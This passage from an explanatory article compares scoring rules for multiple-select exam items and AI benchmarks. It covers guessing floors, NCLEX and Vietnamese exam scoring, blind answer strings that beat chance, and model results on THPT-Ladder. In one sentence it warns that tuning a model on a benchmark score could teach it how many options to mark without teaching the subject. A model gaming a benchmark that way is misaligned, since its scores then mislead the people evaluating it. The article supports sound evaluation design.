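In the widest comparison, *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) rescored past exam answers from students at a German dental school with 41 methods. The data included 1,931 answers to 48 items that stated how many options were correct, and 828 answers to 18 items on which students judged each statement true or false. The mean score per item ranged from 0.02 to 0.98.

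Those two extremes come from different kinds of item. The means ranged from 0.50 to 0.98 on items with a stated number of correct options, and from 0.02 to 0.96 on true-or-false items. In both cases, the lowest mean comes from a rule that deducts a full point for any imperfect answer. Comparing two ordinary rules, exact match and the share of options judged correctly, is more informative. The true-or-false answers averaged 0.51 under the first rule and 0.86 under the second. The school's pass mark is 0.60, so the average performance on these items would fail under exact match and pass under the other rule. On the items with a stated number of correct options, the same two rules gave 0.75 and 0.90.

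A score of 80 percent on a multiple-select test therefore means little unless the reader knows the scoring rule. But the rescored dental exams, like the simulated exams of Pink and colleagues, can't show how a harsher rule would have changed the answers.

A scoring rule that raised or lowered average scores would do no harm if it also ranked respondents more dependably. Test designers measure this dependability with a reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when respondents who do well on some items also do well on the others. *The Comparison of Methods in Multiple Response Item Type Scoring* (Doğan and Karakaya, 2025) calculates it for eight rules applied to the same answers. The respondents were Turkish eighth-graders preparing for a high school entrance exam; 263 took a mathematics test and 277 took a Turkish test. The table gives the results for four of the rules.

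| Rule | Mean score, mathematics | Mean score, Turkish | Reliability, mathematics | Reliability, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Gaokao-style | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Plus/minus | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Share judged correctly | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Exact match had the lowest reliability on both tests, behind all seven partial-credit rules, though the differences look small. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which relates a test's reliability to its length, switching from exact match to plus/minus scoring raised reliability as much as adding 22 percent more questions to the mathematics test, or 52 percent more to the Turkish test.

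Doğan and Karakaya found no statistically significant difference between the highest and lowest reliability on either test. This is weaker evidence against partial credit than it sounds, because their significance test treats the two coefficients as if they came from separate groups of pupils. Both came from the same pupils' answers, so the test is less likely to detect a real difference. Doğan and Karakaya conclude that no scoring rule is simply good or bad, and recommend lenient rules for finding gaps in pupils' knowledge and stricter ones for selecting candidates.

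Tsai and Suen (1993) reached a similar result in *A Brief Report on a Comparison of Six Scoring Methods*, which applied six rules to items on which respondents judged each statement true or false. The rules did not differ significantly in reliability or in discrimination, which is how well single items separate strong respondents from weak ones, but they produced different mean scores. Tsai and Suen see too little evidence to prefer any of the six rules when the aim is only to rank respondents, but they say that anyone comparing respondents with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark, has to consider the scoring rule when choosing that standard. The same distinction applies to AI benchmarks.

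A leaderboard ranks models, so it belongs to the first case. But developers also compare models with fixed human scores. Zhu and colleagues report that the best of 25 models scored 76.9 percent on MULTI, against 86.1 percent for human experts. The comparison is fair only if the same rule applies to both, and even then the rule can favor one side. Under the Gaokao-style rule, a cautious expert who marks only sure options will gain relative to a model that marks every plausible option.

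### Plus/minus scoring in the American nursing exam

The NCLEX, the licensing exam for nurses in the United States, until recently scored every item as right or wrong. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which administers the exam, introduced a new version in April 2023, according to UWorld's *About Next Generation NCLEX-RN® & NCLEX-PN® Exams*. NCSBN (2023) lists partial-credit scoring among the main changes.

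Houchen (2021), as chair of the exam's committee, set out the proposed rules in *Next Generation NCLEX® Updates*. When candidates may select any number of options, they gain a point for each correct option they select and lose a point for each incorrect one. The score for an item can't fall below zero, so mistakes on one item don't reduce the points earned on others. If an item has four correct options and a candidate selects three of them and one incorrect option, the score is two points out of four.

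When the instructions state how many options to select, the exam adds points for correct selections but doesn't subtract any for wrong ones. Subtraction would achieve little, because each distractor selected takes the place of a correct option and so already loses the test-taker a point. For items with linked answers, such as a doubtful order and the reason for doubting it, a separate rule scores the linked parts together.

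Partial credit was to apply to the new items on clinical judgement, which ask what a nurse should notice and do. These make up 18 of the 70 scored items in the shortest version of the proposed exam, and the other 52 test knowledge. Houchen gave three reasons for the change: measurement would be more precise, partial credit would better suit items that test the range and depth of knowledge, and candidates might consider it fairer.

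Some evidence for the nursing exam's rule came from inside the organization, so it is not independent support. Joe Betts, the organization's director of measurement and testing at the time of the proposal, compared several scoring methods with three colleagues in a 2022 article in *Educational and Psychological Measurement*. They concluded that all the methods had potential, but that plus/minus scoring and true/false scoring, which is the share of options judged correctly, seemed the most promising. This agrees with the Turkish data, where one of these two rules had the highest reliability on each test.

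### Is the gain worth a harder rule?

The nursing exam's scoring rules have not become a general standard. *Defining a Partial Credit Scoring Model for Multiple Response Test Items*, a 2026 conference abstract in physics education, notes that researchers have proposed several methods over the decades and that none has come into consistent, widespread use. It proposes another, in which experts decide which combinations of options deserve credit and data from students help to set the amount. *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations*, a survey of German dental schools, found that the schools scored multiple-select items in different ways and that none used negative points.

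Complexity has held back some of the alternatives. According to Danvy and Rasmussen, three other researchers found the logarithmic rule's format too complex for widespread adoption. Danvy and Rasmussen disagree, but they revised the rule partly to make scores easier to predict. Under the original version, students needed a warning that questions with more distractors were worth more.

Benchmark designers can put even a complicated scoring rule in a language model's prompt, but people have to understand the results. A reader can understand "one point for each correct option, one point off for each wrong one, never below zero" without training and can check a score by hand. Few readers could do the same with a rule that uses a logarithm or credit estimated from data.

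The available comparisons don't show that the more elaborate rules measure knowledge better than simple ones. In Doğan and Karakaya's comparison, Tarasowa and Auer's method had a reliability of 0.83 in mathematics and 0.76 in Turkish, while plain plus/minus scoring had 0.83 and 0.78. On this evidence, most of the gain comes from giving partial credit at all, so a benchmark can get it with a simple rule.

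## How much can a guesser still earn under each rule?

A blind guess on a four-option, single-answer item earns 0.25 points on average. On a multiple-select item, the average depends on the scoring rule and on how many options the guesser marks. In the earlier example with options A to D and the key {A, C}, a guesser who hasn't read the item can flip a coin for each option and mark it on heads, or mark a fixed number of options at random, choosing the number that scores best under the rule.

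The table gives the average score for each way of guessing, with the best result under each rule in bold.

| Rule | Coin flip per option | Mark one | Mark two | Mark three | Mark all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.063 | 0 | **0.167** | 0 | 0 |
| Share judged correctly | **0.500** | **0.500** | **0.500** | **0.500** | **0.500** |
| Plus/minus, minimum of zero | 0.188 | **0.250** | 0.167 | **0.250** | 0 |
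| Gaokao-style | 0.125 | **0.250** | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard index | 0.354 | 0.250 | 0.389 | 0.458 | **0.500** |
| Ladder | 0.306 | 0.300 | **0.333** | 0.300 | 0.250 |

The plus/minus row works as follows. Coin flips produce 16 equally likely answers, and only {A, C} earns a full point. Four answers contain one more correct option than distractors and earn half a point: {A}, {C}, {A, B, C} and {A, C, D}. The other 11 earn nothing, so the average is:

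(1 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/16 = 3/16 = 0.1875

A guesser who marks a single option does better, averaging 0.25 points, because that option is correct half the time and then earns half a point.

Under the ladder, the score depends on the number of correct judgements. Of the 16 answers, one gets no judgement right, four get one right, six get two, four get three and one gets all four. The average is:

(1 × 0 + 4 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.50 + 1 × 1)/16 = 4.90/16 = 0.30625

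A guesser who marks two options at random hits the key one time in six and earns a full point. Four times in six, the guesser marks one correct option and one distractor, which counts as two correct judgements and earns 0.25 points. The remaining pair, {B, D}, earns nothing. The average score is 1/6 + 4/6 × 0.25 = 1/3.

Partial credit can raise the expected score from guessing above the 0.25 of a single-answer item. A guesser who flips a coin for each option earns more than 0.25 under three of the five partial-credit rules. Under the other two, plus/minus and Gaokao-style scoring, that guesser earns less, but one who marks a single option earns exactly 0.25. Exact match is the only rule that keeps every guesser below 0.25.

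The best blind strategy is to mark every option under the Jaccard index, two under the ladder and one under the Gaokao-style rule. Tuning a model on a benchmark's score could therefore teach it how many options to mark without teaching it any of the subject.

Tarasowa and Auer's method deducts points only for marks beyond the number of correct options. As intended, it gives nothing to a respondent who marks every option. But a guesser who marks two of the four options at random never exceeds that number, so they lose no points and average 0.50.

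The share of options judged correctly has the joint highest floor in the table. Its advantage over the other rules is that every blind strategy earns the same 0.50, so there is a single number to subtract for guessing. Luck also matters slightly less than on a single-answer item. A coin-flipper's score has a standard deviation of 0.25 points per item, half of the 0.50-point range between chance and full marks. On a single-answer item, the standard deviation is 0.43, which is 58 percent of that item's range above chance.

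This advantage disappears when the key doesn't contain exactly half the options. In Tarasowa and Auer's example with five options, two of them correct, a blank answer earns 0.60 and marking everything earns 0.40. They report that learning platforms gave credit for blank answers in this way, including in several online courses from Stanford University.

### What the minimum of zero does

Without the minimum of zero, a coin-flipper would average zero on this item under plus/minus scoring. Each of the five answers that earn points is matched by one that loses the same number. For example, {A, C} earns one point and {B, D} loses one, while {A} earns half a point and {B} loses half. The minimum raises the negative scores to zero but leaves the gains, which account for the entire 0.1875 average.

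The cancellation works only because the item has as many distractors as correct options. In general, with c correct options and d distractors among n, a blind mark is worth on average:

c/n × 1/c − d/n × 1/c = (c − d)/(nc)

Under plus/minus scoring, if most of the options are correct, each blind mark gains points on average, so a guesser's best strategy is to mark them all. *Next Generation NCLEX and the New Essentials* (Schwartz and Williams, 2022), which covers the American nursing exam, explains the rule with a question that lists five American football players and asks which of them played for the Chicago Bears. Three did. The candidate in the example marks two of the three and one wrong player, and earns 2 − 1 = 1 point out of three. Someone who knows nothing about football and marks all five names also earns 3 − 2 = 1 point.

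Morgan's variant subtracts 1/d for a distractor instead of 1/c, so marking an option at random has an expected score of c/n × 1/c − d/n × 1/d = 0 for any answer key, as long as negative scores are allowed.

Examiners who must avoid negative scores for the legal reasons Kanzow and colleagues give can apply a minimum of zero to the whole test instead of to each item. On 100 items like the one with the key {A, C}, a coin-flipper then averages about two points in total, because gains and losses on individual items mostly cancel out before the minimum applies. With a minimum on every item, the coin-flipper averages almost 19 points.

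### Knowing how many options are correct

The table's best score for exact match is 0.167, for a guesser who knows that the key has two options and picks one of the six pairs. A guesser who doesn't know how many options the key has would have a one in 15 chance of matching it, if each of the 15 possible answers is equally likely to be the key.

Knowing how many options are correct helps a guesser more when an item has more options. On a ten-option item, a guesser who knows that three are correct has one chance in 120 of choosing the right set, compared with one in 1,023 for a guesser who doesn't know the number.

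Under partial credit, the effect of stating the number of correct options depends on the other rules. If respondents must mark exactly two options, a guesser under plus/minus scoring can no longer mark just one, and their average falls from 0.25 to 0.167. The nursing exam drops the deduction for wrong choices when it states the number of correct options. A candidate who picks two of four options at random gets one of the two right on average and earns 0.50 of the available points.

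Language models score much higher when they are told how many options are correct, and little of the gain comes from blind luck. When Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) stated the number in the prompt in *SATA-BENCH*, exact match averaged over three models rose from 33 to 54 percent. Even on the benchmark's items with six options and two correct ones, a blind guesser who knows the number would match the key only 6.7 percent of the time. On items with 15 options and five correct ones, the chance is one in 3,003. Most of the gain must come from models that identified some of the correct options but otherwise selected the wrong number of them. Stating the number therefore makes the task itself easier, in addition to raising the score a guesser can expect.

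### Vietnam's ladder and the people it was meant to stop

Vietnam's high school graduation exam has used the ladder since 2025, when 1.13 million candidates took the exam. The reformed exam has three kinds of question: single-answer questions with four options, groups of four statements that the candidate judges true or false, and questions with a short written answer. Each group of statements is worth up to one of the exam's ten points.

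Officials presented the new format partly as a remedy for guessing. The news outlet Công Thương reported that the chance of getting full marks at random on a group of four statements is one in 16, compared with one in four on a four-option question. *Graduation exam will reduce the probability of getting points by "randomly circling" answers* (Báo Hải Dương, 2024) reported the education ministry's estimate that a random guesser's score in mathematics would fall from 2.5 points to 1.975.

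Both figures are correct, but neither shows that the true-or-false questions reduce what a guesser earns. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a coin-flipper averages 0.30625 on a group of four statements, as derived above. A guesser would average 0.25 on four-option questions worth the same point in total. The partial-credit ladder makes full marks by luck rarer but raises the guesser's average score by 22.5 percent, because guessers often get partial credit.

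The effect on a whole exam depends on its mix of questions. The table combines the exam structure from Le's *The Ministry of Education and Training of Vietnam to issue the structure* with the random scores that Nguyen and colleagues calculated.

| Subject | Four-option | True-or-false groups | Short answer | Random score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12 | 4 | 6 | 1.975 |
| Physics, chemistry, biology, geography | 18 | 4 | 6 | 2.350 |
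| English | 40 | 0 | 0 | 2.500 |
| History, economics and law, informatics, two technology subjects | 24 | 4 | 0 | 2.725 |

(Informatics prints six true-or-false groups, of which each candidate answers four.)

Mathematics has a low random score because a guesser earns nothing on its short-answer questions. The subjects that combine 24 four-option questions with four true-or-false groups have a higher random score than English, which has only four-option questions. In history, a candidate who guesses every answer can expect 24 × 0.0625 = 1.5 points from the four-option questions and 4 × 0.30625 = 1.225 from the true-or-false groups.

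### A fixed answer that beats the coin

If the key were equally likely to be any of the 16 patterns of true and false, every fixed answer would earn the same average score as coin flips. In real keys, some patterns are more common than others. Nguyen and colleagues examined the official keys for 20 exams, one for each subject and year that had true-or-false questions and a key available to them. They looked for a single pattern to use as the answer to every group of four statements without reading them.

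The best answer string was "true, true, false, false", which they call DDSS after the Vietnamese words for true and false. It made up 14.5 percent of the keys, compared with the 6.25 percent expected if all patterns were equally common. To avoid hindsight, they chose the string for each exam using only the other 19, and got DDSS every time. It earned between 11.07 and 24.25 percent of an exam's total marks from the true-or-false questions alone. Coin flips on those questions earn 12.25 percent on average, and DDSS beat that on 18 of the 20 exams.

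The answer keys are skewed differently in different subjects. In mathematics, the first statement was true in every question in both years. In geography in 2026, the first statement was true only 29 percent of the time, the second 74 percent, the third 33 percent and the last 14 percent. Someone who knew this and always answered "false, true, false, false" would judge about three of the four statements correctly on average, compared with two for someone flipping a coin.

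Unbalanced answer keys also affect *MULTI*, the benchmark of mostly Chinese exam questions that uses Gaokao-style scoring. Zhu and colleagues published two blind baselines for it, one that marks or skips each option at random and one that always gives the most frequent answer. The two score almost the same on single-answer questions, at 30.8 and 30.7 percent, but on multiple-select questions random marking earns 22.5 percent of the points and the most frequent answer 36.3 percent.

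Part of the reason is that the multiple-select questions have 2.8 correct options on average, mostly among the first four, so an option marked blindly is usually correct. B is correct in 1,571 of the 2,143 questions. A respondent who marked only B every time would earn 26 percent of the available points, more than random marking earns.

Whether several models beat guessing depends on the baseline. Five older models, including VisualGLM and the first Qwen-VL, scored between 26.9 and 33.4 percent on the multiple-select questions, above random marking but below always choosing the most frequent answer. Under exact match, they scored at most 3.9 percent, below both random marking (6.5 percent) and the most frequent answer (21.0 percent). Models that usually mark just one option would produce this pattern, because a single mark can earn partial credit but can never match a key with several options.

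The problem extends beyond the weakest models. On a hard subset of 500 questions, GPT-4o-mini earned 18.5 percent on the multiple-select items, above the random baseline of 13.3 percent but far below the 33.2 percent earned by always giving the most frequent answer.

### What the ladder costs a model

Nguyen and colleagues built the THPT-Ladder benchmark from 632 items in 21 of the Vietnamese exams, covering 11 subjects, and scored eight models by the official rules. Each model saw one item at a time, in Vietnamese, along with any figures it included. For the true-or-false questions, they compared the official score with proportional credit, which gives 0.25 points for each correct judgement and so equals the share of options judged correctly.

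The ladder is convex, so each further correct judgement adds more than the one before. Compared with proportional credit, a respondent scores 0.15 points less with one statement right, 0.25 less with two or three right, and the same with none or all four right.

| Model | Statements judged correctly | Official points per question | Loss against proportional credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 0.949 | 0.024 |
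| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 0.948 | 0.020 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.5% | 0.881 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.6% | 0.884 | 0.042 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 0.867 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.6% | 0.830 | 0.066 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.2% | 0.735 | 0.108 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.6% | 0.597 | 0.159 |

The loss tends to be larger for weaker models, but accuracy alone doesn't determine it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged more statements correctly than Qwen3.5-27B but earned slightly fewer points, because its mistakes were spread over more questions. At Sonnet's accuracy, the official score could range from 0.869, if almost every mistake fell on a different question, to 0.932, if the mistakes fell on as few questions as possible.

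The same arithmetic can give a blind guesser a higher score than a capable model. On the 2026 biology exam, Qwen3.5-27B and the string DDSS each had 11 of the 16 statements correct, so proportional credit would have given both 2.75 points. The table shows their scores under the ladder.

| | Correct judgements in the four questions | Official points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3, 2, 3, 3 | 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.75 |
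| DDSS | 2, 4, 1, 4 | 0.25 + 1 + 0.10 + 1 = 2.35 |

The string matched two keys completely, while the model came close on three questions but got none of them completely right. A convex rule assumes that a complete answer reflects solid knowledge, which is usually reasonable for a respondent who reads the questions. Here it rewarded a coincidence over 11 judgements that the model had at least tried to reason out. Four questions are a small sample, and the model did far better than the string overall. But in every subject except English, just four true-or-false questions account for 40 percent of a candidate's marks.

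A coin-flipper earns 0.50 under proportional credit and 0.306 under the ladder, so proportional credit isn't a neutral standard for measuring the loss. Applying the chance formula to each score, using that rule's own floor, gives InternVL3.5-8B 0.51 under proportional credit and 0.42 under the ladder. The gap shrinks from 0.159 to 0.09 for that model and from 0.042 to 0.02 for Qwen3.5-27B. So a good part of what the ladder seems to take away is credit that a guesser would have earned under proportional credit.

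The ministry publishes the distribution of candidates' marks, so Nguyen and colleagues could place each model among the people who took the same exam. The most striking result was on the 2025 history exam, where Qwen3.5-27B would rank at the 90th percentile of 481,293 candidates under proportional credit but ranks at the 77th under the official rules. The candidates' own marks came from the official rules in both cases, and they too would have gained from proportional credit. The 13-point drop therefore measures the error of scoring a model by one rule and people by another, which is easy to make when a benchmark borrows exam questions without the marking scheme.

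Models also have to be compared with candidates who took the same year's exam. A mark of 6.00 in economics and law was higher than the marks of 8 percent of candidates in 2025 and 74 percent in 2026, when the exam was much harder. The older exams had been public for over a year, so models could have seen them in training, but Nguyen and colleagues found no statistically detectable drop in model performance on the 2026 exams after allowing for the change in difficulty.

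### Publishing the best blind score

Some benchmarks already report the score that random guessing would get alongside their results. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two sets of cybersecurity questions that can have several correct options, and scored them by exact match. Luck explains almost none of the models' scores on either set. On questions about malware, with up to ten options, models got 23 to 34 percent right, compared with about 0.63 percent for random guessing. On questions about threat reports, with up to six options, they got 43 to 53 percent right, compared with about 1.7 percent for random guessing.

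Deason and colleagues also report Jaccard scores, which have a much higher guessing floor than exact match. Marking every option earns c/n under the Jaccard index, or 0.50 on a six-option item with three correct options. A benchmark that reports both metrics therefore needs a separate floor for each.

A random baseline can also be too low, as *MULTI* and the Vietnamese exams show. The score of the best blind strategy is more useful and easy to find. Benchmark developers can run every fixed answer through their scoring program, along with simple policies such as marking two options at random, and see which scores highest without testing a model. They should choose the strategy on one part of the questions and score it on another, as Nguyen and colleagues did, because the best of many strategies on a short test will owe part of its score to luck.

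If a fixed string does well, shuffling the options will remove any advantage that comes from their position. Shuffling won't help if the keys tend to contain the same number of correct options, because a guesser can still mark that number. Varying the number makes this harder, but it also lets a guesser gain again by marking every option on items where most are correct. Authors therefore need to recalculate the blind score after each change to the test, and print it for the same questions and scoring rule as the models' results. DDSS earned 0.61 points per true-or-false question on its best exam. InternVL3.5-8B averaged 0.60 across all the exams, and readers can't tell from that average alone how much of it required knowledge.

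## How does a consistency penalty within an item work?

A consistency penalty compares the marks with one another, whereas the scoring rules so far compare each mark with the key. The penalty adds little when two marks contradict each other, such as marking that a reaction both releases and absorbs heat, because at least one of them is a distractor and plus/minus scoring already deducts a point for it. It matters more when a statement is true but supports only some of the possible answers. For example, a patient's high fever may be a good reason for one treatment and irrelevant to another.

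In a coupled item, the respondent picks an answer and then marks the reasons that support it, and the examiner scores the two parts together. The value of each mark therefore depends on the other marks. Csaba wanted to avoid this dependence so that respondents could predict their scores.

The main example comes from physics. In *Coupled Multiple-response vs. Free-response Conceptual Assessment*, Wilcox and Pollock (2014) rebuilt the Colorado Upper-division Electrostatics Diagnostic (CUE), which tests third-year university students on the physics of stationary charges, so that a spreadsheet could score it. Students originally wrote out their answers, and graders needed considerable training before scores from different universities were comparable. Ordinary multiple choice didn't work because many students gave justifications that were correct but incomplete. So Wilcox and Pollock collected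 the most common justifications from several semesters of written answers and listed them as reasons students could select.

### One item and its points

Q3 on the test describes a solid cube with positive charge in one half and negative charge in the other, so that the total charge is zero. Without calculating anything, the student has to choose the easiest way to find the electric field or potential at a point 50 side lengths away. The student picks one of eight methods, including "none of these", and then marks all the reasons, from a list of seven, that support the chosen method.

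The best method is multipole expansion, which approximates the field of a distant object by its simplest nonzero part. For this cube, that part is the field of a dipole, a pair of equal and opposite charges. Direct integration, which adds up the contributions from every bit of the cube, also works but is laborious.

| Method picked | Points for the method | Reasons that earn points with it | Most the reasons can earn |
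|---|---|---|---|
| Multipole expansion | 3 | The point is far from the cube (1.5); the cube will look like a dipole (1); the symmetry doesn't suit other methods (0.5) | 2 |
| Direct integration | 1 | The integral form of Coulomb's law gives the field (0.5) | 0.5 |

The three reasons for multipole expansion are worth three points in total, but a student can get at most two points for them. A student who marks the distance and either of the other two reasons therefore gets all five points for the item. A student who marks only the dipole as a reason gets four, and one who picks the right method but can't justify it gets three.

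The penalty applies when a student marks a reason that is inconsistent with the chosen method. For example, one listed reason is that symmetry allows a calculation with a cubical Gaussian surface, an imaginary box around the charge. This is false here, and it belongs to a different method, Gauss's law. Marking an incorrect or inconsistent reason typically limits a student to at most three of the five points, no matter how many good reasons the student also marks. The deduction mostly cancels the credit for reasons and leaves the credit for the method.

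Students neither gain nor lose points for marking statements that are true but irrelevant. Wilcox and Pollock added this exception after finding in interviews that students who knew the right method often marked such statements simply because they were true. Without it, the penalty would have lowered the scores of students who understood the physics but read the instruction too loosely.

This kind of scoring scheme takes a lot of work to build. Q3 has eight methods and seven reasons, so someone has to decide for each of the 56 pairs whether the reason supports the method, conflicts with it or does neither. The new CUE took several years to develop and validate, even though the questions and a large stock of written answers already existed. One question, on the sign of an electric potential, had so many valid lines of argument that a full list of reasons would have been too long to print.

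### What random answers earn

Wilcox and Pollock scored 100 computer-generated random sets of responses by these rules, and the average was 13 percent. They compare this with the 20 to 25 percent that a student can expect from guessing on a standard multiple-choice test, and credit the consistency checks with helping to lower the score from guessing.

The checks penalize random guessing. Suppose that three of the seven reasons on Q3 are inconsistent with multipole expansion. A respondent who guesses that method correctly and then flips a coin for each reason has only a one-in-eight chance of avoiding all three.

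Besides the penalty, the two kinds of test differ in their number of options. The range of 20 to 25 percent applies to items with four or five options, while Q3 has eight. A single-answer item with eight options has a chance floor of 12.5 percent even without a penalty. On Q3, a random choice of method earns (3 + 1)/8 = 0.5 points on average, or 10 percent of the total, before any reasons count. The extra options could therefore explain much of the fall from 20 or 25 percent to 13. Measuring the penalty's effect would require scoring the same random responses with and without it.

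### Comparison with written answers

To check that the coupled version measured the same thing as the older written version, Wilcox and Pollock split each of two successive classes at the University of Colorado Boulder in half, matching the two groups on average midterm score. The 45 students who took the coupled version averaged 54.3 percent, and the 49 who took the written version averaged 54.6 percent.

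The two versions also ranked students about equally well. Scores on each version correlated at 0.79 with the students' course exam scores. The reliability coefficient was 0.82 for the coupled version and 0.85 for the written one. Students took 35 minutes on either version, which suggests that they read the reasons carefully.

Wilcox and Pollock chose the points for each combination to reproduce the marking of the written test, which makes the match between the averages less surprising. The groups were also small, and each average has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about eight points in either direction.

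They then rescored the coupled version strictly, giving credit only for the right method with all the necessary reasons and no inconsistent ones. The average dropped to 42.8 percent, significantly below that of the written version. This is evidence for partial credit, but it reveals little about the consistency penalty, since an inconsistent reason lowers the score under both schemes. A follow-up, *Validation and analysis of the coupled multiple response Colorado upper-division electrostatics (CUE)* (Wilcox and Pollock, 2015), mentions that they had tried simpler schemes, some without partial credit and some without deductions for inconsistency, and that the full scheme agreed best with the written scores. This remark is the most direct support for the deductions, but it comes without figures.

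A list of reasons also can't include every good reason a student might have. When Wilcox and Pollock sorted the written justifications by the reasons printed in the coupled version, 74 percent contained at least one of them. Another 11 percent contained only sound reasons that weren't on the list, and 15 percent contained only unsound or irrelevant ones. On a benchmark, a capable model could lose points if it solves a problem in a way the item's author didn't foresee, because no option would match its reasoning.

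### When the reasons give away the answer

A professor who reviewed the test worried that students with no idea how to begin could work out the method from the reasons listed below it. In Wilcox and Pollock's 16 interviews, some students did look for hints in the reasons. This seemed to help mainly those who already did well on the test and in the course, and they could explain the method properly when asked. Other students followed an unsuitable reason to the wrong method. Wilcox and Pollock concluded that the hints didn't inflate scores significantly.

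However, three of the 16 questions, including Q3, were significantly easier in the coupled version. On Q3, students who saw the list were more likely to pick multipole expansion and less likely to pick direct integration than students who had to write their answers. The interviews suggested that this was because of the listed reason "the cube will look like a dipole", which strongly hints at the method. On another of the three questions, students recognized good justifications that they hadn't produced themselves.

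On Q5, the list had the opposite effect. A tempting but false reason seems to have drawn students away from the right method and toward Gauss's law. Hints and lures may roughly cancel out over a whole test, as they seem to have done here, but a benchmark's author can't count on that, especially because language models are often good at picking up cues in the options.

### Consistent and wrong

The 2015 study gave the coupled test to 421 students in 15 courses at nine institutions. The average was 52.6 percent and the reliability was again 0.82, so the format held up outside the university that developed it. Wilcox and Pollock also examined whether students' answers and reasons fitted together. They sorted the responses to each question into three groups:

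- Consistent: the student marked at least one reason that supports the chosen answer and none that clashes with it.
- Inconsistent: the student marked at least one clashing reason, even if other marked reasons support the answer.
- Neither: the student left one part blank, picked "none of these", or marked only reasons that neither support the answer nor clash with it.

On every question but one, more than half of the responses were consistent and at most 32 percent were inconsistent. Wilcox and Pollock report that most students' selections were consistent even when wrong, and take this as a sign that students were meaningfully connecting answers and reasons, not guessing at random. The percentages combine right and wrong responses, so they don't show how consistent the wrong ones were on each question.

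Q5 is a clearer example. Students again had to pick the easiest way to find the field outside an object, here a uniformly charged sphere with a round hole off to one side. The right method is superposition, which means treating the object as a complete sphere plus a smaller sphere of opposite charge where the hole is, and adding the two fields. Of the 421 students, 191 chose this and 176 chose Gauss's law, which makes such problems easy only when the charge is symmetrical, and the hole breaks that symmetry.

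Of the 176 students who chose Gauss's law, 156 marked one or both of two false reasons: that the location of the hole doesn't matter, or that the object behaves like a uniform sphere with a little less charge. A student who believed either reason would be right to choose Gauss's law, so a consistency check doesn't penalize these responses. These students lose points because their answer is wrong, as they would on an ordinary test.

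The reasons students marked showed more about their thinking than their choice of method alone. Ten students chose Gauss's law but marked the two reasons that describe the correct strategy, so they may have planned to apply the law to each sphere separately. Of the 191 students who chose superposition, 34 also marked one or both of the false reasons, though they would have received full marks on an ordinary item. Wilcox and Pollock think these 34 students were subtracting one charge from another when they should have been adding fields.

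Responses were generally consistent, but far more were inconsistent on a question that asks for two graphs, one of the electric field and one of the potential near a charged disk. Each option for the first graph agrees with at most one option for the second, and nothing in the question indicates that the two should agree. Students need to know physics to see which graphs belong together, whereas they can match a reason about a "Gaussian surface" to Gauss's law from the wording alone.

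### The nursing exam's linked answers

The American nursing exam uses "rationale scoring" for sentences with linked blanks. It gives credit only if the answers are consistent, but deducts nothing if they aren't. In Houchen's example, one blank is for a doubtful order and the other is for the fact about the patient that makes it doubtful.

Hensel (2021), in *Overview of Next Generation Questions*, sets out the rules for two kinds of sentence. A sentence with two blanks, a cause and an effect, is worth one point, which the candidate gets only if both are right. A sentence with three blanks, one cause and two effects, is worth two points. If the cause is wrong, the candidate gets nothing, even if both effects are right. If the cause is right, each correct effect earns a point, but the cause alone earns nothing. The NCLEX still uses this method, which NCSBN's *NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin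 April 2026* (2026) lists as one of three ways to award partial credit.

The two-blank rule is exact match applied to a pair. If each blank is a drop-down list with four options, a candidate who fills both at random gets the point one time in 16. The rule gives less credit for partial knowledge than the CUE's does. A candidate who questions the right order for the wrong reason gets nothing, while a physics student in the same position can keep three points out of five. The stricter rule may suit nursing, because a nurse who makes the right decision for the wrong reason could make a wrong one with the next patient.

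A candidate with partial knowledge can guess correctly more often than one time in 16. Suppose each of the four orders goes with exactly one of the four facts, and a candidate can match them but doesn't know which order is doubtful. By picking one of the matching pairs at random, that candidate gets the point one time in four.

### One answer, several scores

Couplet scoring, another method from physics education, scores each answer separately for every skill the item is meant to test, because one answer can show several abilities. Vignal, Geschwind and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Overview of couplet scoring in content-focused physics assessments*, and call each pairing of an item with a skill a couplet.

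In one item, a student times 20 swings of a weight on a spring at 28.42 seconds, with an uncertainty of 0.4 seconds, and has to report the time for one swing. Dividing both numbers by 20 gives 1.421 seconds and 0.02 seconds. The item tests whether students can work out the uncertainty and whether they then round the result to match it.

| Answer, in seconds | Uncertainty worked out correctly | Digits match the uncertainty |
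|---|---|---|
| 1.421 ± 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.421 ± 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.42 ± 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.42 ± 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 ± 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.4 ± 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

The last answer is wrong but internally consistent. The student forgot to divide the uncertainty by 20, then rounded correctly for the uncertainty they had. Couplet scoring gives full credit for the rounding and no credit for the uncertainty, whereas an ordinary answer key would give none for either. It therefore rewards consistency as a skill, separately from correctness.

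Blind guessing scores higher under this method than under ordinary scoring. A random pick from the six answers has an expected score of 0.50 on the first skill and 0.33 on the second, or 0.42 on average, compared with 0.17 if only the fully correct answer counts. Vignal and colleagues designed the method to show instructors what a class has and hasn't learned, and points gained by guessing do less harm for that purpose than on a leaderboard.

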